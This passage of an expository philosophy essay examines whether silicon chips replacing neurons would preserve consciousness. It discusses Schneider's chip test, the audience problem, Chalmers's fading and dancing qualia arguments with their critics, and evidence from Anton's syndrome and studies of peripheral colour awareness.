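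If Schneider and Mandik are right, a loss of experience would tend to show in what the patient says, the likelihood ratio would be above 1, and the test would work. But their reason for expecting this is weak. They appeal to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they say they don't see. That damage removes both the cells and the signals they sent. The missing signals alone could therefore explain the patients' complaints, so the complaints don't show that patients would report a loss of experience if the signals continued. Schneider and Mandik also mention blindness denial, in which patients who can't see insist that they can. This is an odd example because those patients' reports about their sight are unreliable, although Schneider and Mandik also count odd behaviour as a sign.

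A chip also might not have to block anything. If the engineers build it to send the signals the neurons would have sent, it sends no alarm because the neurons wouldn't have sent one.

### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel think the chip test has a flaw even if everyone builds the chips in good faith. They argue that because there is no agreed theory of consciousness, it would help to have a "neutral" test, whose result would satisfy people with conflicting theories. It would be for people who are unsure beforehand whether silicon can support experience and who would accept the result.

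The patient is *r*₀ before the operation and *r*ₙ after the last replacement. If *r*ₙ says that she has just introspected and is as conscious as ever, the audience doesn't believe her, or at least doesn't think her word settles the matter. If her word did settle it, they could skip the gradual test, replace the whole brain at once and ask her. Gradual replacement produces the same *r*ₙ, so it helps only if the patients in between, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, deserve trust that *r*ₙ doesn't.

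Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that they don't, whatever one thinks introspection is. Some philosophers hold that genuine introspection can't go wrong, for instance because a proper introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, in the way that "I'm having *this*" seems to. Others hold that it is a fallible process that gathers information about a separate mental state. Crossing these two views with two attitudes to silicon gives four positions:

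| | Doubts that silicon can support experience | Already thinks that it can |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection can't go wrong | Should doubt that the half-replaced patient is introspecting at all | Doesn't need the test |
| Introspection can go wrong | Should doubt that the half-replaced patient introspects reliably | Doesn't need the test |

For the doubter in the top row, if *r*ₙ has no experience, then *r*ₙ isn't introspecting when she says that she is conscious, and some other process is producing her words. But a patient late in the series is built almost exactly like *r*ₙ, so the same process may be producing that patient's words too. The doubter in the bottom row allows that *r*ₙ may introspect and get it wrong, and has the same reason to think that the patients before her get it wrong. Replacing the neurons slowly doesn't prevent this, since people often fall into an error more easily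 by small steps than all at once. It might help if any loss were sure to come early, while the patient was still nearly all neurons, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to expect that. Even then, introspection might not detect that kind of loss.

A defender of Schneider could say that early patients differ in principle from *r*ₙ, because the parts of their brains that introspect are still made of neurons, and we trust those in everybody else. The toy case of the thirsty patient answers this defense. Her introspection module is biological and works perfectly, so we can trust it to read the replies from region B correctly, but the chip sends those replies. The doubter worried from the start that a chip might do the work of a brain region without supporting the experience, and nothing the module does with the chip's replies bears on that worry.

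The audience is people who think an unchanged report would be about as probable without experience as with it, which makes their likelihood ratio close to 1.

Schneider's other proposal, the AI Consciousness Test, developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, has the same difficulty. The examiners keep an AI from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it can make sense of reincarnation or of two people swapping bodies. In their Nautilus article *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, Udell and Schwitzgebel ask who would have the "specifically middling skepticism" that makes the test useful. Someone who thinks consciousness needs a biological brain can regard a pass as a mechanical performance, while someone who readily attributes consciousness to sophisticated machines doesn't need convincing.

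The chip test can give evidence to people such as Schneider and Mandik, who think that silicon can support experience only if it can do the neurons' whole job, and that it may well not be able to. An unchanged report should raise their confidence that silicon can support experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for people like this but expect them to be rare. Even for them, the patient's introspection is a roundabout way to find out whether the chip does everything the neurons did. The engineers could record what the chip sends and compare it with what the neurons used to send. The patient's report that a red card looks "bright red" would add nothing if the recordings agreed in every detail, and would hardly make up for any differences between them.

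### Tuning the chips until nobody complains

Even if rough chips did let a loss of experience show, Schneider's procedure would tend to hide it again. This is an inference from her account of how the engineers would work, not her own claim. When a patient reports a loss, the engineers make another chip, and they keep trying for years if necessary, so they are selecting chips by what patients report.

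Suppose that if silicon chips never support experience, 95% of designs make the patient complain, because the loss is very hard to miss, and that if silicon does support experience, no patient complains. For a single design, an unchanged report is then 20 times as likely if silicon supports experience (a probability of 1 versus 0.05), which is strong evidence that it does. Now suppose that the company is willing to try many designs, each with an independent 5% chance of drawing no complaint if silicon never supports experience, and that the public hears only that it has found one patients are happy with. If silicon never supports experience, the probability that the company finds such a design in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

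| Designs the company will try | Chance of a pass without experience | Likelihood ratio | 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.60 |

By the time the company has gone through a hundred designs, the announcement is worth almost nothing.

Somebody who could see all the company's records would be able to judge better, because the failures are evidence too. But their weight would be hard to estimate, since designs also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a design passes one time in ten if silicon supports experience and one time in twenty if it doesn't. A pass at the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 2. Each earlier failure multiplies that by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. If the fourteenth design is the first to pass, the ratio for the whole record is 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way.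 Schneider's second qualification, that a failure may be the engineers' fault, is reasonable, but a company could also use it to justify dismissing the failures and publishing only the pass.

Real engineers would arrive at a chip that draws no complaints faster than this, because they wouldn't try designs at random. If a patient said that the left side of the card had gone grey, they would find whatever in the chip's output had led her to say so and change it. Perhaps the chip was sending weak signals, the card looked grey to her, and the repair brings the colour back. Or perhaps the chip supports no experience, this somehow disturbed its signals, and the repair removes the disturbance without restoring the experience. In both cases she ends up saying that the card is bright red. Engineers who tune a chip until the complaints stop could therefore make something that works just like a sham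 chip without anybody intending to deceive the patient. This counts against Schneider's reason for expecting us to know about sham chips, which is that somebody would have to set out to make one.

The obvious remedy is to settle the chips' design before asking any patient about it, test it once, and publish the result whatever it is. Schneider takes a similar precaution in her AI Consciousness Test by keeping the machine from learning how people talk about consciousness, so that it can't pick up the right answers. The chip test has no such precaution to keep the answers the engineers hope for from influencing the chips' design.

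With the remedy in place, the first row of the table would apply. But engineers who can't use the patient's reports would naturally try to match the activity of the neurons instead. The better they succeed, the closer the chips come to an exact match, and with an exact match the ratio is 1 again. So the test would be informative only for chips that match the neurons closely enough that ordinary faults seldom cause complaints, but not so closely that a loss of experience couldn't change the patient's reports. Such chips may exist, but nobody has said how to recognise them without already knowing which chips support experience.

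### What the test can still check

Udell and Schwitzgebel think the chip test can still be useful to theorists who care about how a system is organised at a scale between single neurons and outward behaviour. These theorists might worry that a whole-brain device could behave just like the patient but be organised quite differently inside. For example, it might pass signals straight from input to output, with few of the loops that run back and forth in a brain. This would be hard to detect by talking to it. But if surgeons put in the replacement a piece at a time, each piece has to work with neighbours that are still neurons, responding to their signals and sending back the signals they need. A device with the wrong organisation should cause trouble at some point during the replacement.

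An uneventful replacement would therefore be evidence that the chips have the right organisation down to about the size of the pieces. Anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on organisation at that scale would then have good reason to believe that the patient is still conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel give the example of supporters of integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. But the result is evidence about experience only if we assume a theory of this sort, so the test is no longer neutral between theories. The test would also have a medical use, because if a patient says that she can't see anything to her left, the surgeons should stop, whatever they believe about silicon and consciousness.

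Schneider has since presented the chip test as one of several. Her chapter *How to Catch an AI Zombie* includes it in a provisional framework with the AI Consciousness Test and a measure of integrated information. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, she replies to a critic who thought the AI Consciousness Test set the bar too high. She says she always meant it as a sufficient condition for consciousness, not a necessary one. She also says she has always argued for a toolkit of tests, which now includes Spectral Phi, a measure she developed with Mark Bailey.

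This is a fair answer to that critic, but it doesn't solve the audience problem, because Udell and Schwitzgebel object that passing the test isn't sufficient. A toolkit of tests is useful if some of them work. The likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, so a test with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the product. A high measure of integrated information in a brain full of chips could make someone who accepts the theory behind the measure more confident that experience remained, but it would do so equally without the patient's report.

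## What the subject would believe while experience faded

Halfway through the operation, the patient looks at the red card and says "bright red". At least four accounts of her mind fit those words:

- She has lost most of her experience of the card and knows it, but can't say so.
- She has lost most of it and sincerely believes that she hasn't.
- There is no fact of the matter about whether she is having any experience.
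- She has lost nothing, and what she says is true.

When the chips match, we can't tell from her report which account to accept. But we might be able to rule some out by looking at what they imply about belief and the laws of nature. Chalmers defends the last account this way. He argues that a patient who knew of her loss would have beliefs that nothing in her brain could explain, and that a patient who didn't know would be wrong about herself to an unbelievable degree.

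### The patient who wants to cry out

Searle imagines a patient who goes on talking normally while her experience shrinks to nothing, and who knows she is losing it. In the passage Chalmers quotes, she is amazed to find that she no longer controls what she does. She wants to cry out that she is going totally blind, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

This patient's beliefs about her experience are true, but they have no effect on anything she says or does, so nobody else could learn of them.

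Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could produce these beliefs. Unless we accept a very strong form of dualism, he says, we should expect a belief to affect how a system works somewhere, even if it never affects behaviour. Without the operation, the patient would have been thinking something like "what a bright card", but now she is supposed to be thinking "I'm going blind", feeling amazed and wanting to shout. Her remaining neurons can't be producing the new thoughts, because they are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation. Searle would hardly say that the chips are having them. The only other possibility is that the neurons and chips produce them together without changing any signal that either sends, which Chalmers thinks would be magic.

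Chalmers's reply assumes that beliefs depend on functional organisation. Many people would accept the weaker assumption that beliefs depend on the physical state of the brain, but that isn't enough, because replacing part of the patient's brain with silicon changes its physical state and so could change her beliefs. Chalmers doesn't prove the stronger assumption. He argues that without it the rules connecting beliefs to matter would be arbitrary, with the same organisation producing "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. Someone who agrees with Searle could answer that a change of material might affect beliefs for the same reason, whatever it is, that it affects experience.

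That answer works better for some beliefs than for others. Suppose that when the patient thinks "it looks like *this*", her thought contains the experience it is about. If the red fades, the thought changes too, even though her neurons and chips send the same signals as before. But Searle's patient has many other new thoughts. She notices a loss, is amazed to hear her own voice, and wants to shout. Each of these states would have to lead to the next without any neuron or chip behaving differently. Her brain couldn't store a memory of her amazement either, because it stores only what it would have stored if her experience had not faded. So she would need a second train of thought, with its own memory, that left no trace in her brain. Chalmers compares this to a disembodied mind. It would be strange for Searle to accept one, because he thinks minds depend on the causal powers of brains.

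### Joe at the basketball game

If the patient can't know that her experience has faded, she must be wrong about it. Joe, the half-replaced subject in Chalmers's argument, is in this position. At a basketball game, he talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He says he can see many subtly different shades of red, though most of them look the same to him. He complains about the noise, which he hears as a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache, which he feels as a slight twinge.

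The argument runs:

1. Suppose that a complete silicon isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of isomorphs leading from the person to the silicon one, in which each differs from the next by a single neuron.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes all at once or fades.
4. If it vanished at a single swap, the laws of nature would contain a brute discontinuity unlike any we know of, so this is very unlikely.
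5. If it faded, someone in the middle of the series would be conscious, rational and free of any functional fault, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. Conscious, rational beings without such faults can generally judge their own experience correctly, so this is very unlikely too.
7. Therefore a silicon isomorph without experience is very unlikely.

Joe matters more here than Robot, Chalmers's name for the complete silicon isomorph. If Robot has no experience, then what it says about its experience is false too, but Chalmers finds this easier to accept because there is no subject who could be mistaken. Joe has experiences and is thinking clearly, yet he couldn't find out what those experiences are like however hard he tried.

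Chalmers doesn't need Joe's testimony for this argument, just as he doesn't need to run the switch experiment. On a functional view of judgement, Joe's organisation determines that he will judge that the uniforms look bright red to him. If subjects like Joe are generally right about how things look to them, as the sixth premise implies, then the uniforms probably do look bright red to him. Chalmers bases that premise on what we know about ordinary people, not on Joe's reports, so the fact that those reports are guaranteed doesn't by itself refute the argument.

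The argument limits which probabilities we can consistently hold. Suppose you think there is a 0.4 probability that the patient loses her experience during the operation. You also give a 0.02 probability to its vanishing at a single swap and 0.05 to its fading as Joe's does. If those are the only two ways to lose it, your probability that she loses it should be 0.07, so you have to change at least one of your three numbers. Chalmers wants you to lower the 0.4, but you could instead decide that people like Joe are more probable than you thought. Which change is better depends on how good your reasons are for the sixth premise.

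### Flipping the switch

Even if nobody could be like Joe, a silicon isomorph might still have different experiences from ours. If Robot saw blue where the original person sees red, the subjects in the middle of the series might see something in between, such as purple. Unlike Joe, they would be right to say that the colours they saw were vivid and distinct. Chalmers therefore needs another argument against inverted qualia, and he bases it on switching between a neural circuit and its silicon copy.

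Chalmers imagines stopping the replacement at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice. So somewhere in the series, two subjects differ in at most a tenth of their brains, but their experiences differ enough that one person who had both would notice. Chalmers takes himself to be the first subject, who sees red, and calls the second Bill, who sees blue. The backup circuit in Chalmers's head is a copy of the circuit in Bill's. It always receives the usual signals, so its activity keeps matching that of the neurons.

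When someone flips the switch, Chalmers becomes just like Bill, apart from some idle neurons. He should therefore see blue without noticing any change. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia" because the colours would dance before his eyes if someone kept flipping the switch. The same argument works against absent qualia, except that the colour would change from vivid to tepid and back.

Chalmers replaces only a tenth of the brain because, if he replaced half, someone could say that the switch creates a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a change. But replacing smaller portions takes more steps, and a small enough difference in experience could be spread over those steps without anyone noticing. For example, dark red might gradually become a slightly darker red. Chalmers replies that colour experience may depend mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, and that surgeons could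 replace that area all at once.

He also thinks that anyone who takes dancing qualia seriously should worry that it is happening to all of us. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. If material can affect experience without affecting function, the colours we experience might be changing all the time without our noticing. This is a bigger problem for someone who thinks that every physical detail could matter than for someone who thinks that experience needs living neurons, because a neuron with some new molecules is still a neuron.

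In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was an even more convincing case against absent qualia than the fading qualia argument, because the change in experience is so sudden and striking. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

There is a good reason to prefer it. To notice that an apple has turned from red to blue, you have to compare how it looks now with your memory of how it looked before. Schwitzgebel draws on this in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* when he points out that after a blink you might experience a slightly different shade of maroon and miss the change, because your memory for colours is too coarse. Red and blue are much further apart, but the person with the switch has no memory suited to tracking the difference, because both circuits leave the same traces. Joe's mistake doesn't depend on memory, because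 it is about what he is experiencing at that moment.

### Whether anything is wrong with Joe

The sixth premise applies to Joe only if nothing is wrong with his thinking. Chalmers says that Joe's rational processes work as well as his own, because he and Joe are functional isomorphs. He therefore sets aside patients who are blind but deny it, because their thinking is impaired in a way that Joe's isn't.

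Ned Block objected in 2023 that something is wrong with Joe. As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, which is naturally counted as a functional pathology. Chalmers can answer that Joe's organisation is the same as a healthy person's, but this assumes that nothing can be wrong with someone whose organisation is normal. Block says that this assumption begs the question against people who think the material matters too.

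Schwitzgebel's thirsty patient shows how both of them can be partly right. Her introspection module works perfectly when tested on its own. But if the silicon doesn't produce any experience of thirst, she can no longer use the module to find out whether she is experiencing thirst. If Joe's experience has faded, his introspection has the same problem.

We can therefore read the sixth premise in two ways. If "no functional fault" requires introspection to be connected to experience in the right way, the premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't apply to Joe. If it means only that the subject's organisation is normal, the premise applies to Joe, but we have much less evidence for it. Everyone whose introspection we have any reason to trust has had both a normal organisation and a brain made of neurons, so their cases can't show whether the organisation would be enough for trustworthy introspection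 without the neurons.

Schwitzgebel also applies the audience problem for the chip test to Chalmers's argument. He argues that people who doubt what Robot says about its experience have no good reason to trust Joe. The reason for doubting Robot is that its parts would produce the same words without any experience, and this is also true of the parts that produce Joe's words, however much experience he has left. So Chalmers could not dismiss doubts about Robot as irrelevant by replying that his premise is only about conscious beings.

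Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a firmer basis for his claims about introspection, but says he wouldn't be surprised if someone found one, because something about Joe does seem bizarre. This seems fair, since Block's objection shows that Joe wouldn't be an exception to anything we have observed, but not that Joe is probable.

People who accept the objection have to accept that a person could be awake, sensible and attentive, and still have no idea what her own experience was like. They can still trust ordinary people's introspection, because ordinary people all have brains made of neurons. But they can't assume that introspection would be reliable in a clear-thinking conscious being without such a brain.

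### Whether experience could vanish at one swap

Other critics question the fourth premise. Chalmers considered the objection that in some physical systems a tiny change has a very large effect. He answered that the effect still depends continuously on the cause, so there are always cases in between, and that continuous laws can't combine to produce a discontinuous one. If experience behaved like this, it would pass quickly through a faded stage, and Joe's case would still arise.

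Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez reply to this in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024). They agree that a system with continuous equations changes continuously from moment to moment. But they argue that we often care more about its stable fixed points, the states it spends most of its time near, and that these can disappear abruptly.

Mogensen gives their example. Let *H* be how vivid a person's experience is, and let *L* correspond to the number of active neurons in the brain. The rate at which *H* changes is

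*LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

Vividness settles where this rate is zero. One such value is always *H* = 0. The others satisfy *L* + *H*² − *H*⁴ = 0, which gives *H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2. The larger solution is the stable one. If the patient starts with vivid experience and *L* falls slowly, her vividness settles at these values:

| *L* | Vividness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
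| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

The example only works if *L* can go below zero. When *L* is below −0.25, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so there are no positive solutions and vividness can only settle at zero. If replacing one neuron took *L* below −0.25, experience would go from fairly vivid to absent, although the equation itself contains no jumps.

This weakens Chalmers's argument, because it shows that experience could be lost at a single swap without a brute discontinuity in the laws. But Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. Mogensen also argues that *H* still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, at a speed we can't call fast or slow without further assumptions.

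The second criticism becomes more serious when we work out how quickly the fall begins. Vividness starts to drop from 0.71 at about 0.007 per unit of time when *L* is −0.26, but at about 0.00007 when *L* is −0.2501. The smaller the step past the threshold, the more slowly the fall begins, and one neuron in a hundred billion is a very small step. If the unit of time is a microsecond, the patient might lose her experience before she could finish a sentence. If it is a minute, she might spend weeks in Joe's position, telling the doctor that a card was bright red as her experience of it faded.

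Chalmers remarks that if one swap could remove experience, a surgeon could make it blink on and off by exchanging a neuron for a chip and back. That doesn't follow from the equation. Zero is also a stable value for vividness whenever *L* is negative, so once vividness has reached zero, putting the last neuron back doesn't restore it. The surgeon would have to put back enough neurons to take *L* above zero. But then two patients with equal numbers of neurons, both at *L* = −0.10, could differ completely in experience, one with vividness 0.94 and the other with zero, because of what the surgeon did to them earlier. Any physical difference between their brains that explained this would have to leave all the signals unchanged. If nothing physical explained it, their present experience would depend directly on their past, which Chalmers thinks is hard to believe.

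Mogensen has another reason for not finding the blinking absurd. Some researchers suggest that ordinary experience may come in discrete frames with gaps between them. If so, we wouldn't expect anyone to notice the gaps, because nobody is there to notice during a gap. The patient might fail to notice a complete loss of experience for the same reason.

### When it is unclear whether she has a brain

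Mogensen's own reply is that the patient's experience doesn't have to either vanish at a definite swap or fade. He starts from the biological theory that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain. The chips keep the pattern the same throughout the operation, but they affect whether it still counts as a pattern of *brain* activity. There is presumably no exact number of neurons at which an organ stops being a brain.

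He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is unclear whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it is clearly never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, it may be unclear whether the half-replaced patient still has her original vivid experience of the card, but she clearly doesn't have a pale one.

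One theory of vagueness makes this precise by considering all the acceptable ways of drawing an exact line. A statement is true if it comes out true wherever we draw the line, false if it comes out false wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. Suppose, only for illustration, that there are three acceptable lines, on which a brain must have at least 30%, 50% or 70% of its neurons. The patient's experience is then as follows:

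| Neurons left | Line at 30% | Line at 50% | Line at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Vivid red | Vivid red | Vivid red |
| 60% | Vivid red | Vivid red | None |
| 40% | Vivid red | None | None |
| 20% | None | None | None |

With 60% of her neurons left, it is neither true nor false that she sees red, though it is closer to true than with 40% left. "She sees a pale card" and "she is conscious and wrong about how the card looks" are both false in every cell of the table, so nobody in the series is like Joe. It is also not true of any particular swap that it ended her experience, since the end falls at a different place in each column.

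With half her neurons replaced, the patient may still be wrong to say that she is definitely conscious, because she may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Mogensen doesn't think this should worry us. Chalmers's premise is a generalisation about conscious beings, and we have no uncontroversial examples of people in this in-between state to show us how they judge their own consciousness.

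This reply requires that there can be borderline cases of experience, which many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find impossible. If we know how much bronze and how much gold a statue contains, whether to call it bronze is only a question about how to use a word. It is harder to believe that whether a patient is in pain could be only a question of that kind. Mogensen answers that there are few explicit arguments against borderline cases and that those arguments face serious difficulties. He adds that animals evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life is also hard to believe in. Insisting on a sharp line also comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false, because what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

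### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries but that we can't find out where they are. On their view, one particular swap ends the patient's experience. The theory behind the table partly shares this consequence, because "Some swap or other ended her experience" is true in every column, even though we can't say of any particular swap that it did so.

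Mogensen argues that this isn't as strange as Chalmers makes it sound. He imagines writing out a sentence about a man called Teru, who is wearing bright yellow socks, over and over, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter down the page, but as long as there is a sentence at all, it describes socks of exactly the same brightness. Eventually the marks are too faint to form a sentence, and they no longer describe anything.

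An experience also represents things, such as a red card, and we can distinguish what it represents from the brain state that represents it. Perhaps only the brain state degrades as the chips go in. The patient would then experience a bright red card right up to the swap that ended her experience. Mogensen adds that when people try to attend to an experience, they mostly attend to what it represents. If you try to examine your experience of a blue sky, you end up looking at the blue of the sky. So even if the degradation changed what the patient's experience was like in some other way, we shouldn't be surprised if she missed it.

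The comparison with fading handwriting shows how a gradual change could end in a sudden loss with no faded stage in between. But it works best if the gradual degrading makes no difference to what the experience is like. If it does make a difference, the patient is wrong about some part of her own experience, and Mogensen has to argue that the mistake is small. If it doesn't, she loses nothing until the replacement of a single neuron ends her experience entirely. The comparison helps us understand how that could happen, but it gives us no reason to think brains work this way unless we already hold a biological theory.

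Nick Bostrom has suggested that Joe's experiences might have the same quality as the original person's, but that Joe has less experience, in the sense that there is more pain when two people are in pain than when one is. Mogensen replies that this doesn't answer the argument, because it leaves open what happens at the end of the series. If the quality stays the same throughout, Robot is conscious, and if the last swap removes it, the loss is again sudden.

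### Replacing all the visual neurons first

Suppose the surgeons replace only the neurons that carry visual information. If experience needs neurons, we would expect the patient to hear and feel as before but to have no visual experience. She would still say that she saw a red card, and on a functional view she would believe it. This would be an even worse form of Joe's problem, and the vagueness of "brain" doesn't solve it, because all her visual neurons are definitely gone.

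Mogensen avoids this by denying that parts of an experience can survive on their own. On his view, which he calls *neural holism*, activity in the patient's hearing areas supports an experience of sound only because it belongs to a larger pattern of brain activity that brings together everything she is experiencing. That pattern still includes the visual information, which the chips now supply. If the pattern still counts as brain activity, she keeps her whole experience, including the red card. Otherwise she loses all of it, not just sight.

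People blinded by damage to the visual cortex still hear, but Mogensen can explain this. The visual information is missing from the larger pattern, and what is left consists entirely of brain activity.

Neural holism has some odd consequences for a biological theorist who accepts it. As long as the whole still counts as a brain, the chips in the patient's visual areas help give her an experience of red as good as the original. So silicon can do the visual neurons' part in supporting experience, provided there are enough neurons elsewhere. And if the surgeons keep replacing neurons outside her hearing areas, she could eventually lose her experience of sound, even though they haven't replaced any of the neurons that carry it.

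Mogensen supports neural holism with *phenomenal holism*, the more general view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. One argument for this view is that it explains why a person's sights, sounds and pains at a given moment all belong to one overall experience. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so he cannot easily object to it here.

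Other defenders of the fading argument can reject holism, but Mogensen thinks some of the best reasons for doing so weaken another part of the argument. One is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that activity within areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If that is right, sight could be lost on its own. But activity confined to those areas may not be available to the processes people use to introspect and report. A healthy person could then have visual experiences that she couldn't judge correctly, which the sixth premise says we shouldn't expect. Mogensen allows that defenders may be able to avoid this problem, since the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on such a theory.

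Indeterminacy adds a third probability to the two from the basketball game. Someone who gives it a probability of 0.1 can put the chance that the patient ends up without experience at 0.17 instead of 0.07. But only biological theorists who accept holism can do this. According to Mogensen, Block favours a theory much like Lamme's, on which the patient could lose visual experience while keeping auditory experience. To defend such a theory, he has to accept that she could have no visual experience while thinking clearly and being sure that she sees a red card.

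## Whether people fail to notice large losses of experience

Some people who have gone blind are sure they can see. They look like counterexamples to Chalmers's claim that rational conscious beings can generally judge their own experience correctly. He presents this claim as an observation about "every case with which we are familiar", excluding people who are distracted or irrational, so evidence from humans could count against it.

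When someone seems not to notice a large loss of experience, there are three possible explanations. They may have lost the experience without noticing. Their experience may never have been as rich as they supposed, so they had little to lose. In both of these cases, they are mistaken about their experience. The third possibility is that the brain filled the gap, so they are wrong about the world but right about their experience.

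### Blind patients who insist that they see

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman whose strokes had damaged her occipital lobes, the parts at the back of the brain that process vision. She walked into objects but denied that she had lost her sight, and she gave invented accounts of her surroundings, apparently in good faith (confabulation). Doctors call blindness with denial and confabulation Anton's syndrome.

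Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by damage to the occipital lobes do not know that they are blind, is rare. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* counts fewer than 30 published cases since 1965. Most people with this kind of blindness are aware of it, and nobody is sure why a few are not. The patient in that report, a 39-year-old man, also had large injuries to the right frontal and parietal lobes, which may explain why he was unaware. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* instead favours the explanation that injury to the fibres of the parietal lobe disconnects brain areas, so the areas that form judgements about sight might get no signal that sight has failed. A third suggestion, in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, is that the damage reaches the visual association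 cortex, which processes signals from the first visual areas.

We can set aside the second reading, because nobody thinks sighted people have so little visual experience that going blind would make no difference to it. But the third reading is hard to exclude. The woman may have had vivid mental images of a room and taken them for sight. She would then have been right that she was having visual experiences, even though she was wrong about where the furniture was. Her collisions fit this reading and a complete loss of visual experience equally well, and Chalmers says only that such patients "likely" have no visual experience.

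He has an answer to the first reading, so he doesn't need the third. His claim is about rational beings whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired. Once the mechanisms that form beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes", and a patient might equally believe that he is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, the half-replaced subject, is sensible in conversation, draws normal inferences and doesn't confabulate.

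One patient's history supports this answer. The man in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct* had strokes in both occipital lobes at about the age of 52, which left him able to do little more than tell light from dark, but he didn't deny his loss of sight. Five years later, he had further strokes and developed Anton's syndrome, in which blind people deny that they are blind. So losing nearly all his sight wasn't enough to make him wrong about it, and something else had to go wrong too.

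It is less clear that the patient's reasoning was also impaired. If the disconnection theory is right, a patient might reason perfectly well but lack information. But a patient who reasoned well would also realize he was blind after walking into the furniture a few times. People with Anton's syndrome explain such evidence away, but Joe has never had any, because he walks around furniture as well as anyone. Mogensen says that Chalmers needs to explain why a replacement patient's unnoticed blindness is harder to accept than Anton's syndrome, which actually exists. Chalmers can point to this difference, although Block would answer that Joe has a pathology too. The difference makes Anton's syndrome a poor precedent for Joe, but it doesn't show that a case like Joe's is impossible.

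### Draining the colour from the edges of a scene

Healthy people make better test cases because nobody can blame their mistakes on brain damage. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 of them virtual-reality headsets and no task except to explore filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance. Each person saw four ordinary 20-second scenes, then a fifth that was in full colour for only the first seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the computer gradually removed the colour from everything except a circle around the point where the person was looking. An eye tracker kept the circle centred on their gaze, and everything outside it stayed grey for the last eight seconds.

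The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether the colours had looked different. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no to all four and, after hearing the trick explained, still said they hadn't noticed it. Four groups of 40 people each saw a circle of a different size. The smallest, with a radius of 10 degrees, was about as wide as a dinner plate at arm's length, and 30% of people missed the change. That rose to 50% at 17.5 degrees, 65% at 25 degrees and 83% at 32.5 degrees.

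Afterwards, the experimenters put everyone back into the same scene and switched the colour at the edges on and off. They all saw the difference and were astonished to have missed it. Their eyes could evidently detect the colour, so the limit was in how they processed it.

Chalmers could say that these people were distracted, since they were watching the dancers and not the edges of the scene. A second experiment partly answers this objection. Cohen and colleagues told 20 people who had already taken part to look out for fading colour and press a button when they saw it. They noticed it half the time when the coloured circle had a radius of about 37.5 degrees, compared with 17.5 degrees when they weren't looking for it. The procedures differed in other ways, but attention seems to have helped a great deal. These people still missed a loss of colour, but only near the very edge of a display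 that stopped at 45 degrees. The claim that people can miss such a loss across most of their visual field depends on extending the result to parts of the field that the headset didn't cover.

Cohen and colleagues prefer the second reading, that people see much less colour than they think. On the first reading, they suggest, people may have experienced the grey but forgotten it before the questions began, or experienced it but been unable to use the experience to answer. They admit that asking questions afterwards may be logically unable to exclude either possibility, though they would find it surprising if people immediately forgot so large a change. They also allow that the brain may fill in the colour. That is hard to test, because someone who knows that the tree behind her is green will answer many questions as she would if she were experiencing the green.

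Later work hasn't settled which reading is right. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, built a model of human sensitivity to contrast and colour and applied it to photographs of colourful scenes. He found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness between the centre and the edges of the model's representation. If experience follows that representation, the ordinary belief in a colourful periphery is true, and Cohen's participants had peripheral colour experience to lose. Haun's result makes the second reading less likely, but it doesn't show whether they lost the colour or filled it in.

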